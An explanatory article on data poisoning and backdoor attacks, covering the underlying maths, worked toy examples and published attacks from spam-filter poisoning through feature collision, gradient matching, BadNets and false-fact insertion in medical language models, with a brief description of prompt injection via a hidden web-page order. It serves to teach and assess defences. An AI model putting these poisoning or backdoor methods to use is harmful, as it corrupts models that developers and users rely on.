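# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on AI training sets: how they work and how standards define them

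## Training sets and who can alter them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what an AI model learns. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a phrase. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also be used more crudely, such as to make a model perform worse. Poisoning works because developers fit a machine-learning model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so a person who can change the examples can change the model without touching its code.

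### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training set is the collection of examples a developer uses to fit those parameters. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, which is the output the model should produce. For example, an email might be labeled "spam" and a photograph "stop sign". Most of a language model's training needs no human labels because the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is already in the text.

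Fitting requires a measure of how wrong the model currently is, the loss. For $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and parameters $w$, the training loss is an average:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, and $\ell$ is larger the further that output is from the label $y_i$. The training program computes the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. It repeats this until the loss stops falling.

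A model with a single parameter, $w$, might predict the price of a cable in euros as $w$ times its length in metres. Two genuine examples, one metre for 2 euros and two metres for 4 euros, fit $w = 2$ exactly. An attacker then adds a false example, two metres for 0 euros. If the loss is the squared error, the genuine examples contribute nothing to the gradient at $w = 2$ and the false one contributes 16, so the average over the three examples is 5.33. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ drops from 2 to about 1.73. Further steps lower it to about 1.11, where the gradients from the false and genuine examples cancel out.

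This procedure includes the third example in the average like any other, because nothing marks it as false. The cable model has only one number to adjust, so its fit falls between the true and false prices. A large neural network has far more adjustable numbers and can often fit the genuine and poisoned examples together, so poisoning does not necessarily reduce its overall quality.

Before release, developers evaluate the model on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. A good test score is evidence only of how the model handles inputs like those in the test data, so it can't rule out misbehavior on an input that only the attacker knows to try.

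### Three stages, three sources of data

Large models learn in stages, and different people supply the data for each. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a vast body of text, most of it from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No team of people can read that much text, and anyone who publishes a web page may end up contributing to the training set.

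Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set for a particular purpose. To turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, developers typically train it on answers that people wrote (instruction tuning). They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, they adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The data open to tampering comes from contractors, volunteers and users. Because there are fewer examples than in pre-training, each one has more influence on the training. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is also exposed to whatever was in the original developer's data, which it may be unable to inspect.

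Some systems continue training after they are deployed. A mail filter that retrains on incoming mail takes part of its training set from the people it is meant to stop, and they can observe how the current version behaves before they send the next batch. The documented real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues list are all of this kind. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which by their account updated itself from conversations on Twitter, ran for less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier.

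### Attacks that leave the model alone

Poisoning changes a model's parameters, so every copy of the model carries the fault. It is easy to confuse with attacks on a finished model, such as adversarial examples and prompt injection, which leave the parameters unchanged and affect the model only when it receives the attacker's input. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model err. For instance, a few changes to the image of a stop sign can make a classifier output "speed limit". Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An attacker can hide an order in a web page, such as one to forward the user's messages, and an assistant that reads the page may carry it out.

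Backdoor attacks span training and deployment, since the attacker must corrupt the training data and later present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test inputs. An attacker may also leave the data alone and tamper with the model's parameters, or with a pre-trained component that other developers will build on. This is usually called model poisoning.

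Researchers do not always keep to these distinctions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) introduces poisoning and backdoor attacks as manipulation of training data, but under the same heading it includes an attack that plants a few false documents in the database a chatbot searches before it answers. That attack involves no training and changes no parameters, so it works more like prompt injection.

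### What the attacker can do, and what he knows

The most common assumption is that the attacker can only add examples. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as the normal case because a developer who gathers data from several sources will probably include some untrustworthy data. An attacker who can alter examples the developer already holds is more powerful, but the same paper calls this perhaps less realistic, since the attacker must first have broken into the developer's data store. Alteration does fit the case of people who modify their own data before releasing it so that it will not be useful for training.

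Relabelling changes only the labels, which is roughly what a dishonest annotator could do. Attacks in which the attacker controls the inputs but cannot control the labels matter more in practice. For example, malware detectors learn partly from files that anyone can submit to a shared service, and antivirus software or some other outside process then labels them. An attack that succeeds without control of the labels is called a clean-label attack. Every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a human, so checking the labels will not expose the attack.

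Attackers differ in what they know about a system as well as in what they can alter. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about it but may be able to query the model and see its answers. Most published attacks fall somewhere between. A common method is to train a substitute model on similar data, craft poisoned examples that work against it, and hope that they also work against the real target. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, notes that papers generally call this black-box even though it assumes partial knowledge of the data or the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as gray-box. A claim that an attack needs no inside knowledge is therefore worth checking against what the experimenters gave their attacker.

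*Wild Patterns Reloaded* also points out, as earlier papers had not, that some attacks work as expected only if the attacker knows the test samples too. This requirement is easy to meet when the attacker wants a model to misread one particular photograph of his own, but hard when he wants it to make errors on pictures that other people have yet to take.

White-box experiments are useful because they show how a system holds up against the worst case, but they do not measure how likely that case is. A real attacker may be limited mainly by how many examples he can get into the training set. The owner of one small website controls a few pages, while an employee with write access to the dataset may control all of it.

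### Three numbers to read in any experiment

Nearly every poisoning experiment involves three quantities. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

In this invented example, a developer trains a spam filter three times, each time on 10,000 emails. An attacker wants the filter to let through spam that contains the phrase "blue harvest". The developer tests each version on 2,000 ordinary emails and 500 spam emails containing that phrase.

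| Training set | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 0% | 97% (1,940 of 2,000) | 3% (15 of 500) |
| Labels flipped at random | 2,000 | 20% | 81% (1,620 of 2,000) | 20% (100 of 500) |
| Spam with the phrase, labelled "legitimate" | 100 | 1% | 97% (1,940 of 2,000) | 94% (470 of 500) |

The third filter does as well on ordinary mail as the first, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy has no reason to suspect it. The first row is the baseline, since 3% of this spam gets through without any attack. The figure in the second row is 20% because that filter has become bad at recognising spam in general, not because of the phrase.

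The poisoning rate also depends on what a paper counts as the training set. For example, 100 poisoned emails make up 1% of a set of 10,000 examples but 0.00001% of a set of a billion.

### From malicious errors to language models

Theoretical work on poisoning predates any attack on a working system. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm must, with high probability, find a nearly correct rule from random examples. He assumed that the examples were correct. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) instead let an adversary with unlimited computing power replace a fraction of them. He suspected that learning would then be feasible only if that fraction was very small.

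Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, turned the suspicion into a theorem. If a learner must guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, the share $\beta$ of malicious examples has to satisfy

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the limit is about 9%. The proof constructs two situations that yield identical training data, which a mail filter can illustrate. In the first situation, fake invoices are spam and parcel notices are legitimate. In the second, the reverse is true. Lottery letters are spam and family letters are legitimate in both. The genuine emails in each situation form two piles of 100, one spam and one legitimate. The spam pile holds 90 lottery letters and 10 fake invoices or parcel notices, whichever are spam in that situation. The legitimate pile holds 90 family letters and 10 of the other kind.

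In the first situation, the attacker adds 10 parcel notices to the spam pile and 10 invoices to the legitimate pile. In the second, he does the reverse. Either way, each pile ends up with 10 invoices and 10 parcel notices, alongside 90 lottery letters in the spam pile and 90 family letters in the legitimate pile. The attacker has supplied 10 of the 110 emails in each pile, or 9.1%. No algorithm can do better than guess which situation is real, and a wrong guess misclassifies a tenth of the mail.

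The limit applies however much data or computing power the learner has, but it depends on the attacker being free to invent examples. If errors affect only the labels and occur at random, some kinds of rule remain learnable even when the error rate is close to one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes this as the difference between benign and adversarial noise. For finite classes of rules, Kearns and Li also show that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample works if $\beta$ stays below $\varepsilon/4$, although finding that rule may take impractically long.

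Neither result gives much assurance against a backdoor, because the error in these theorems is an average over ordinary inputs. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary inputs can leave that average unchanged. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* later considered a stronger adversary who sees the sample before tampering with it, which is closer to the position of an insider with access to the finished dataset.

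Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack on actual software to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to Polygraph, a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) instead credits Barreno and colleagues with introducing poisoning attacks, so sources disagree about who came first. The early targets were security tools, which had to learn from material that attackers produced.

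After Gu and colleagues presented BadNets, the first backdoor attack by poisoning, in 2017, research focused mainly on image classifiers. Researchers working on text then had to find triggers that would go unnoticed in writing. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists specific tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among these triggers.

With large language models, researchers began attacking the later stages of training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an attack on instruction tuning in which examples that mention chosen content lead the model to mention it in its answers. It also describes an attack that makes a code-search model return buggy or insecure code. Shi and colleagues put the backdoor in the reward model, and the assistant acquires it during fine-tuning as it learns to produce answers that score well.

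## Poisoning without a trigger: lower accuracy and chosen errors

An attacker who plants no trigger may want the model to do badly on inputs in general, so that its owner stops trusting it or switches it off. This is called availability poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker instead wants wrong outputs on a few inputs or topics he chooses, while everything else works as before. Availability poisoning is easier to notice because it lowers the model's accuracy.

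### The attacker's two-level problem

The developer looks for parameters that make the loss on the training set small. The attacker looks for training examples that will lead the developer to bad parameters. One search sits inside the other, and researchers call this a bilevel (two-level) optimisation problem:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{test}}\big(\hat w(D_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat w(D_p)=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{|D_c|+|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)$$

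Here $D_c$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples, and $|D_c|$ and $|D_p|$ are their sizes. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $w$ with the lowest average loss over the clean and poisoned examples together. Its solution is written $\hat w(D_p)$ because it depends on the poisoned examples. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average loss on genuine examples from outside the training set. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker chooses the $D_p$ that makes this loss largest, usually under a cap on the number of poisoned examples.

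To judge even one candidate set, the attacker has to know what model training on it would produce. He can calculate this for simple classifiers. For a deep network (a neural network with many layers), he would have to trace each poisoned example's effect through every training step, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes as intractable.

A classifier small enough to work out by hand illustrates both levels. Class A has training points at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has points at 8, 9 and 10. Training computes the mean of each class, which is the value with the smallest total squared distance to the class's points. The classifier then assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. The means are 1 and 9, so the boundary is halfway between them at 5, and the classifier labels all six points correctly.

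The attacker adds one point at 49 and labels it A. The mean of A becomes $(0+1+2+49)/4 = 13$, while the mean of B stays at 9. The boundary moves to 11, with B now on its lower side. All six original points lie below 11, so the classifier assigns them all to B. It gets the three A points wrong, and accuracy on the original points falls from 100% to 50%.

| Position of the added "A" point | Mean of A | Boundary | Accuracy on the six original points |
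|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 17 | 5 | 7 | 100% |
| 37 | 10 | 9.5 | 33% |
| 49 | 13 | 11 | 50% |

A point at 17 does no harm. A point at 37 does more harm than one at 49 because it also makes the classifier assign the B point at 10 to A. The most extreme example is therefore not always the most damaging, so the attacker needs an optimisation to choose which data to submit.

The developer can also change the inner problem. If training uses the median of each class instead of the mean, the points 0, 1, 2 and 49 give A a median of 1.5. The boundary sits at 5.25 and accuracy returns to 100%. Accuracy would stay there even if the attacker moved his point to 49 million. Adding a second point at 49 raises the median only to 2. A third gives A as many false points as genuine ones, which moves the median to 25.5 and lowers accuracy to 50% again. One poisoned example in seven halves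 accuracy when training uses the mean but doesn't reduce it when training uses the median, so the poisoning rate alone isn't enough to predict the damage.

Label flipping is a weaker attack, in which the attacker changes labels but cannot choose the inputs, so his false example can't be further out than a genuine one. If he relabels the point at 10 as A, the means become 3.25 and 8.5, and the classifier still assigns all six points to their true classes, including the relabelled one. He can still gain something by choosing carefully which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack by Xiao and Eckert on support vector machines, a type of classifier discussed below, that searches for the flips with the largest effect on classification error.

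### Spam filters and handwritten digits

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word $t$ a score based on how often it has turned up in each kind of mail:

$$P_S(t)=\frac{N_H\,N_S(t)}{N_H\,N_S(t)+N_S\,N_H(t)}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(t)$ and $N_H(t)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. The score is 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail and 1 for a word found only in spam. After adjusting the scores of words that appear in few training emails, the filter combines up to 150 of the most informative words into one score for the email. By default, it classifies emails scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

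The researchers let the attacker write the body of an email but not choose its label, and every attack email entered the training set correctly labeled as spam. The attacker filled these emails with words that legitimate mail uses. Adding a word never reduces the effect of the others, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include as many words as possible, up to an entire dictionary.

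For example, suppose a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails, so its score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing it, the score rises to 0.83. The scores of the other uncommon words in the attacker's list rise at the same time, and legitimate emails contain many such words.

In the experiment, the training set held 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The attacker used the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet postings. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less harm because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

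The 1% figure counts messages, not words, and Nelson and colleagues point out that their attack emails were very long. With 204 messages, about 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written roughly 86% of the text.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, brought the attack closer to the two-level formula. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them. When one training point moves slightly, the best boundary usually shifts smoothly too, so an attacker can calculate which small move would raise the loss most. The researchers copied an example from one class and gave it the other class's label. They then repeatedly retrained the classifier and moved the false example a little in the direction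 that increased the loss on a separate sample, stopping when further moves added almost nothing to the loss.

They tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they present in detail, one crafted image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an image with only its label flipped, which did significantly less harm than the finished image. During the crafting, a 7 labeled "1" gradually lost the bend in its lower stroke and came to resemble a 1.

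One image among 101 is again about 1%, but a training set of 100 images is tiny, and the attacker knew all of it. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random samples, error still rose steadily with the share of poisoned images. The results varied a great deal between samples, which they attribute to the samples' small size.

### A ceiling on the damage

Any experiment of this kind tests one attack, and a cleverer attacker might do worse. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a ceiling on the damage from every possible attack. In their setting there are $n$ clean examples. The attacker sees them all, knows the defence, and adds $\alpha n$ examples of his own. The developer first discards every example that lies too far from the centre of its class, then trains on the rest. If $F$ is the set of examples that would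 pass this filter, the loss on genuine data is, approximately, at most

$$U(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)$$

The first term is the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on the clean data. The second is $\alpha$ times its loss on the worst example that the filter would let through. The bound holds for any $w$. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total is no higher than the total for $w$, which no attack can raise above $U(w)$. If some $w$ makes both terms small, the attacker can't do much harm, whatever examples he sends.

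To find such a $w$, the researchers repeatedly find the permitted example on which the current model does worst and adjust the model to handle it better. The examples they find also form a strong attack, so the same computation gives an upper bound on the damage and shows how much an attacker can achieve. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter removes few clean examples that matter.

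Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to support vector machines on four datasets. The tasks were to tell the digit 1 from 7, dogs from fish (Dogfish), positive from negative reviews (IMDB), and spam from legitimate mail (Enron). The table gives results for the first three.

| Task | Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Class centres the filter uses | Test error without poison | Test error under attack |
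|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30 | True centres | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | 30 | True centres | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB reviews | 3 | True centres | 12% | 23% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30 | Estimated from the poisoned data | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30 | Estimated from the poisoned data | 1% | 22% |

The figures in the first two rows are the worst that any attack in the experiments achieved. The corresponding ceilings were 7% and 10%. The reviews were far more vulnerable, although the attacker added only a tenth as much poison. The researchers attribute this to the number of features. The review data records which of 89,527 different words appear in each review, and most of those words are irrelevant to whether the review is favourable. This gives the attacker many ways to build a harmful example that still passes the filter. The Enron emails were also significantly easier to attack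 than the images.

A filter that knows the true class centres is an idealisation, because a real developer would have to estimate them from data that may already contain poison. The last two rows of the table show the results with estimated centres when poison is plentiful. With up to 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the two image tasks remained safe even when the centres were estimated.

These percentages are relative to the clean data. Adding 30 poisoned examples to 100 clean ones poisons 23% of the combined training set, and adding three poisons 2.9%.

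The ceiling also depends on the loss being convex, meaning it has a single valley that training is sure to find. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution that the calculation doesn't cover. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) addressed this problem for models that learn by gradient descent, with a method that requires about four times as much computation as ordinary training in the simplest case.

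### How little poison is enough

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in July 2020, claims that very little poisoned data can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. The experiments so far support this for some models. Poisoning about 1% of messages was enough for SpamBayes, one image in 101 for the digit classifier with its small training set, and 2.9% of examples for the IMDB reviews. But the claim does not hold in general, since a poisoning rate of 23% barely changed the error on the two image tasks when the filter was given the true locations of the classes.

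Kearns and Li's theorem is sometimes useful here, but it supports less than it may seem to. Their limit on the malicious share of the data is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, or about 4.8% for an error of 5%. This equals $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples for every clean one, which is how Steinhardt and colleagues count. Five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones therefore rule out any guarantee of less than 5% error, and three per 100 rule out a guarantee of less than 3%.

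So the damage that no learner can rule out is roughly proportional to the amount of poison. On the IMDB reviews, however, three poisoned examples per 100 raised the error by 11 percentage points. The comparison is loose, because the theorem assumes that some rule fits the clean data perfectly, and the IMDB classifier was wrong on 12% of reviews before the attack. Still, a sharp drop in accuracy needs an explanation beyond the theorem. The likely causes appear in the class-mean example and the three experiments: a learning rule that extreme examples can shift a long way, a small training set, or very many irrelevant features.

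In theory, corrupting a very small share of the training examples can defeat every efficient algorithm, meaning one that finishes in a reasonable time, on some learning tasks. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* compares an attacker who corrupts a random selection of examples with one who sees the whole dataset and picks which examples to corrupt. The second attacker gains almost nothing over the first if the algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, but can gain a great deal if the distribution is fixed in advance. For any factor $r$, the paper constructs a learning task that an efficient algorithm can handle when a certain share of examples, chosen at random, is malicious. If the attacker picks the examples, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on that task at $1/r$ of that share. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute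 and hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does.

That result confirms ALTAI's claim in the strongest possible form, but only for a task the researchers built from cryptographic parts for the proof. It is not evidence that the same holds for photographs or product reviews.

None of the three experiments trained a deep network, either. In the Dogfish task, a deep network had converted the photographs into numbers beforehand, but the classifier trained on the poisoned data was a support vector machine. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports the 11-point drop in accuracy with 3% poison as an example of deep networks failing catastrophically, but the poisoned model was a linear classifier that classified reviews by which words they contained. That figure therefore doesn't show that a little poison severely reduces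 the accuracy of deep networks.

Deep networks should also be harder to attack in this way, because the attacker cannot solve the two-level problem exactly. Shafahi and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues later reported successful attacks on deep networks, but these had a different aim. Their poison caused one chosen error and was meant to leave accuracy unchanged.

### One chosen error

In targeted poisoning the inner problem stays the same and the attacker's goal changes. He picks a target input $x_t$ and a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, and looks for poisoned examples that make the trained model give that label to that input:

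$$\min_{D_p}\;\ell\big(f_{\hat w(D_p)}(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Geiping and colleagues give the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants it to clear his own bag. The system classifies every other bag correctly, so it passes its evaluation and goes into service with the error undetected.

In an early version of this attack, from the spam filter study, Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. He sends the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and employees. After training on these messages, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and sends the real bid to the spam folder.

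The researchers tried this against 20 legitimate emails, with 300 attack emails and an initial training set of 5,000. The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the original set, but 300 of 5,000 is 6%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker used 100 attack emails and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

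This kind of attack is also harder to screen for. The same researchers tested a defence that rejects any training email that makes the filter noticeably worse at classifying a sample of known mail. It caught every dictionary email but could not tell the contractor's emails from ordinary spam, because the email they were meant to block had not yet arrived and so was not in the sample.

The obvious way to make a model misclassify a chosen image is to put that image into the training set with the wrong label. A large network will memorise it, but anyone who looks at the picture will see that the label is false. A clean-label attack avoids this problem. It also needs no access to the developer's systems, because the attacker can leave images on the web for a program that collects training data to pick up.

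### Feature collision

Most layers of a deep image classifier turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer draws boundaries between the classes in the space of those features. Shafahi and colleagues' attack uses the fact that two images can look quite different to a person and still have almost the same features.

The attacker chooses a target image $t$, say a photograph of a particular fish, and a base image $b$ from the class he wants the fish to end up in, say a dog. He then computes a poisoned image $p$:

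$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$. The first term is small when the poisoned image has nearly the same features as the fish. The second is small when its pixels are close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. A person who looks at $p$ sees the dog photograph and correctly labels it "dog".

The computation starts from the dog photograph and alternates between two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to those of the fish. The second moves the pixels part of the way back towards the original photograph, by an amount that depends on the product of $\beta$ and the step size $\lambda$. If the product is 0.25, for instance, the new image is a blend of 80% of the first step's result and 20% of the original.

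When the developer trains the last layer on $p$ with the label "dog", the boundary moves until $p$ lies on the dog side. The fish photograph has almost the same features as $p$, so it tends to land there too. The attacker doesn't alter the fish photograph, and because it isn't in the training set, training does nothing to move the boundary back.

The researchers tested this on a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They froze every layer except the last and trained that one on 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

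One example in 1,801 is a poisoning rate of less than 0.06%. But the conditions favored the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned image. The researchers say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained all the layers. The network then adjusted its early layers so that the poisoned image regained the features of its own class, while the target's features stayed the same. To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image, at up to 30% opacity, and used many different base images. The network would then have had to find features that separated the target from all the poisoned images at once.

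With 50 such images, the attack made a small network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It worked more often on unusual targets, succeeding for 70% of airplanes that the network had correctly classified with low confidence and 53% of airplanes picked at random. The network started with good parameters and trained for only ten more passes through the data, so the result applies to fine-tuning and is weak evidence about training from scratch.

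The attacker also has to know $f$. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. If the developer uses a different network, the two images may no longer have similar features. The paper therefore measures the distance between features in several networks together, and scales it so that no single network dominates the result.

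### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues found a way to attack networks that start from random parameters. Suppose again that the attacker could add his target to the training set with the wrong label. Every pass through the data would include that example's gradient, and the parameters would move so as to reduce its loss. The researchers wanted correctly labelled images that would produce the same gradient:

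$$\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_w(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\Delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The left side is the gradient that the mislabelled target would contribute, and the right side is the average gradient of $P$ poisoned images. Each poisoned image is a genuine image $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$ and a slight change $\Delta_i$ to its pixels.

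The length of a gradient varies a great deal over the course of training, so the attacker can't make the two sides equal throughout. The researchers settled for matching their direction. If $g_t$ is the target's gradient and $g_p$ the sum of the poisoned images' gradients, they choose the changes $\Delta_i$ to make the cosine similarity as large as possible:

$$\cos(g_t,g_p)=\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

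The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A training step of size $\eta$ along $-g_p$ changes the target's loss by about $-\eta\,(g_t\cdot g_p)$, so any angle below 90 degrees helps the attacker. For example, if a model has two parameters, with $g_t=(3,4)$, $g_p=(4,3)$ and a step size of 0.01, the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the step lowers the target's loss by about 0.24. If $g_p$ were $(4,-3)$, the gradients would be at right angles and the loss would stay roughly the same. In real training, clean images also contribute gradients, and the attack works only if the combined gradient is still aligned closely enough with $g_t$.

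The attacker first trains his own clean model and holds its parameters fixed. He picks images from the class he wants the target to be assigned to and adjusts their pixels in small steps, never changing any pixel by more than a set amount. At each step he also shifts, crops or mirrors the images at random, because developers commonly do this during training and the effect has to survive it. He repeats the process from several random starting points and keeps the best result. In one of the paper's examples, the poisoned images are correctly labelled photographs of labradors, and the trained network misclassifies a photograph of an otter.

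Using gradient matching, the researchers compromised a 34-layer network trained from scratch on ImageNet by altering 0.1% of its images, with no pixel value changing by more than 8. They describe their method as the first to do this on the full dataset. Their attacker knew the design of the developer's network but not its initial parameters or the order in which the data would be used in training. An earlier method, MetaPoison, approximated the two-level problem by simulating a few training steps at a time. The researchers estimate that MetaPoison needed as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data, while gradient matching needs about as much as one.

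In this case, a very small amount of poison succeeds against a deep network, but it does not lower accuracy, so the result does not support ALTAI's claim.

Both groups compare the effect to a backdoor that opens for a single image. A targeted attack works on one unaltered input that the attacker must choose beforehand, whereas a backdoor works on many inputs but uses a trigger that the attacker must add to each one. Correct labels don't protect against backdoors either, since some attackers plant backdoors using clean-label examples.

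### False facts in language models

An attack on a language model is more likely to target its answers about a topic, such as a particular drug, than its response to a single input. Pre-training text has no separate labels to check, and a reviewer has to know the subject to notice a false medical claim written in fluent prose.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* illustrates how such an error might look in a model, although the researchers did not poison any training data. They inserted false biomedical facts by directly altering 1.1% of a language model's weights, which is model poisoning, and checked the method on 1,025 such facts. The altered models repeated the false information, but their performance on other biomedical tasks held up, so a developer who tested only those tasks would find nothing wrong. The experiment does not show how much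 false text an attacker would have to place in a training set to get the same result.

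## Backdoors: a trigger and a hidden response

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must make a single model meet one condition on ordinary inputs and another on inputs with the trigger.

### Two conditions

Let $f_c$ be the model that clean training data would have produced and $f_b$ the model trained on the poisoned data. $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. $D$ is the distribution of inputs, with their true labels, that the model meets in ordinary use. The model $f_b$ has a backdoor if, for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$,

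$$\text{stealth:}\quad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f_b(x)=f_c(x)\big]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon$$

$$\text{response:}\quad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f_b(T(x))=y_t \;\big|\; y\neq y_t\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The probability in the response condition is the attack success rate defined in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019). The definition excludes inputs that truly belong to the target class, because a model should label those $y_t$ anyway. Counting these inputs would give a clean model for ten equally common classes a success rate of about 10%.

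The clean model must also fail the response condition. If $T$ pasted a picture of a speed-limit sign over every stop sign, any good classifier would output "speed limit", and nobody would call that a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) includes this requirement in its definition, so the backdoored model's output on triggered inputs must differ from that of an honestly trained model. Its other conditions are looser, since the backdoored model only has to reach the accuracy its user demands and may give any wrong answer on triggered inputs.

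An ordinary test set is a sample from $D$, so it measures stealth but almost never tests the response. Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million. The probability that a test set of 10,000 examples doesn't contain it is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. If it appeared once, the resulting error would lower the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The developer would need about 700,000 test examples for an even chance of including the trigger. To measure the response directly, the developer would have to test $T(x)$, which requires guessing the trigger or searching for it.

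### A weight that clean data never changes

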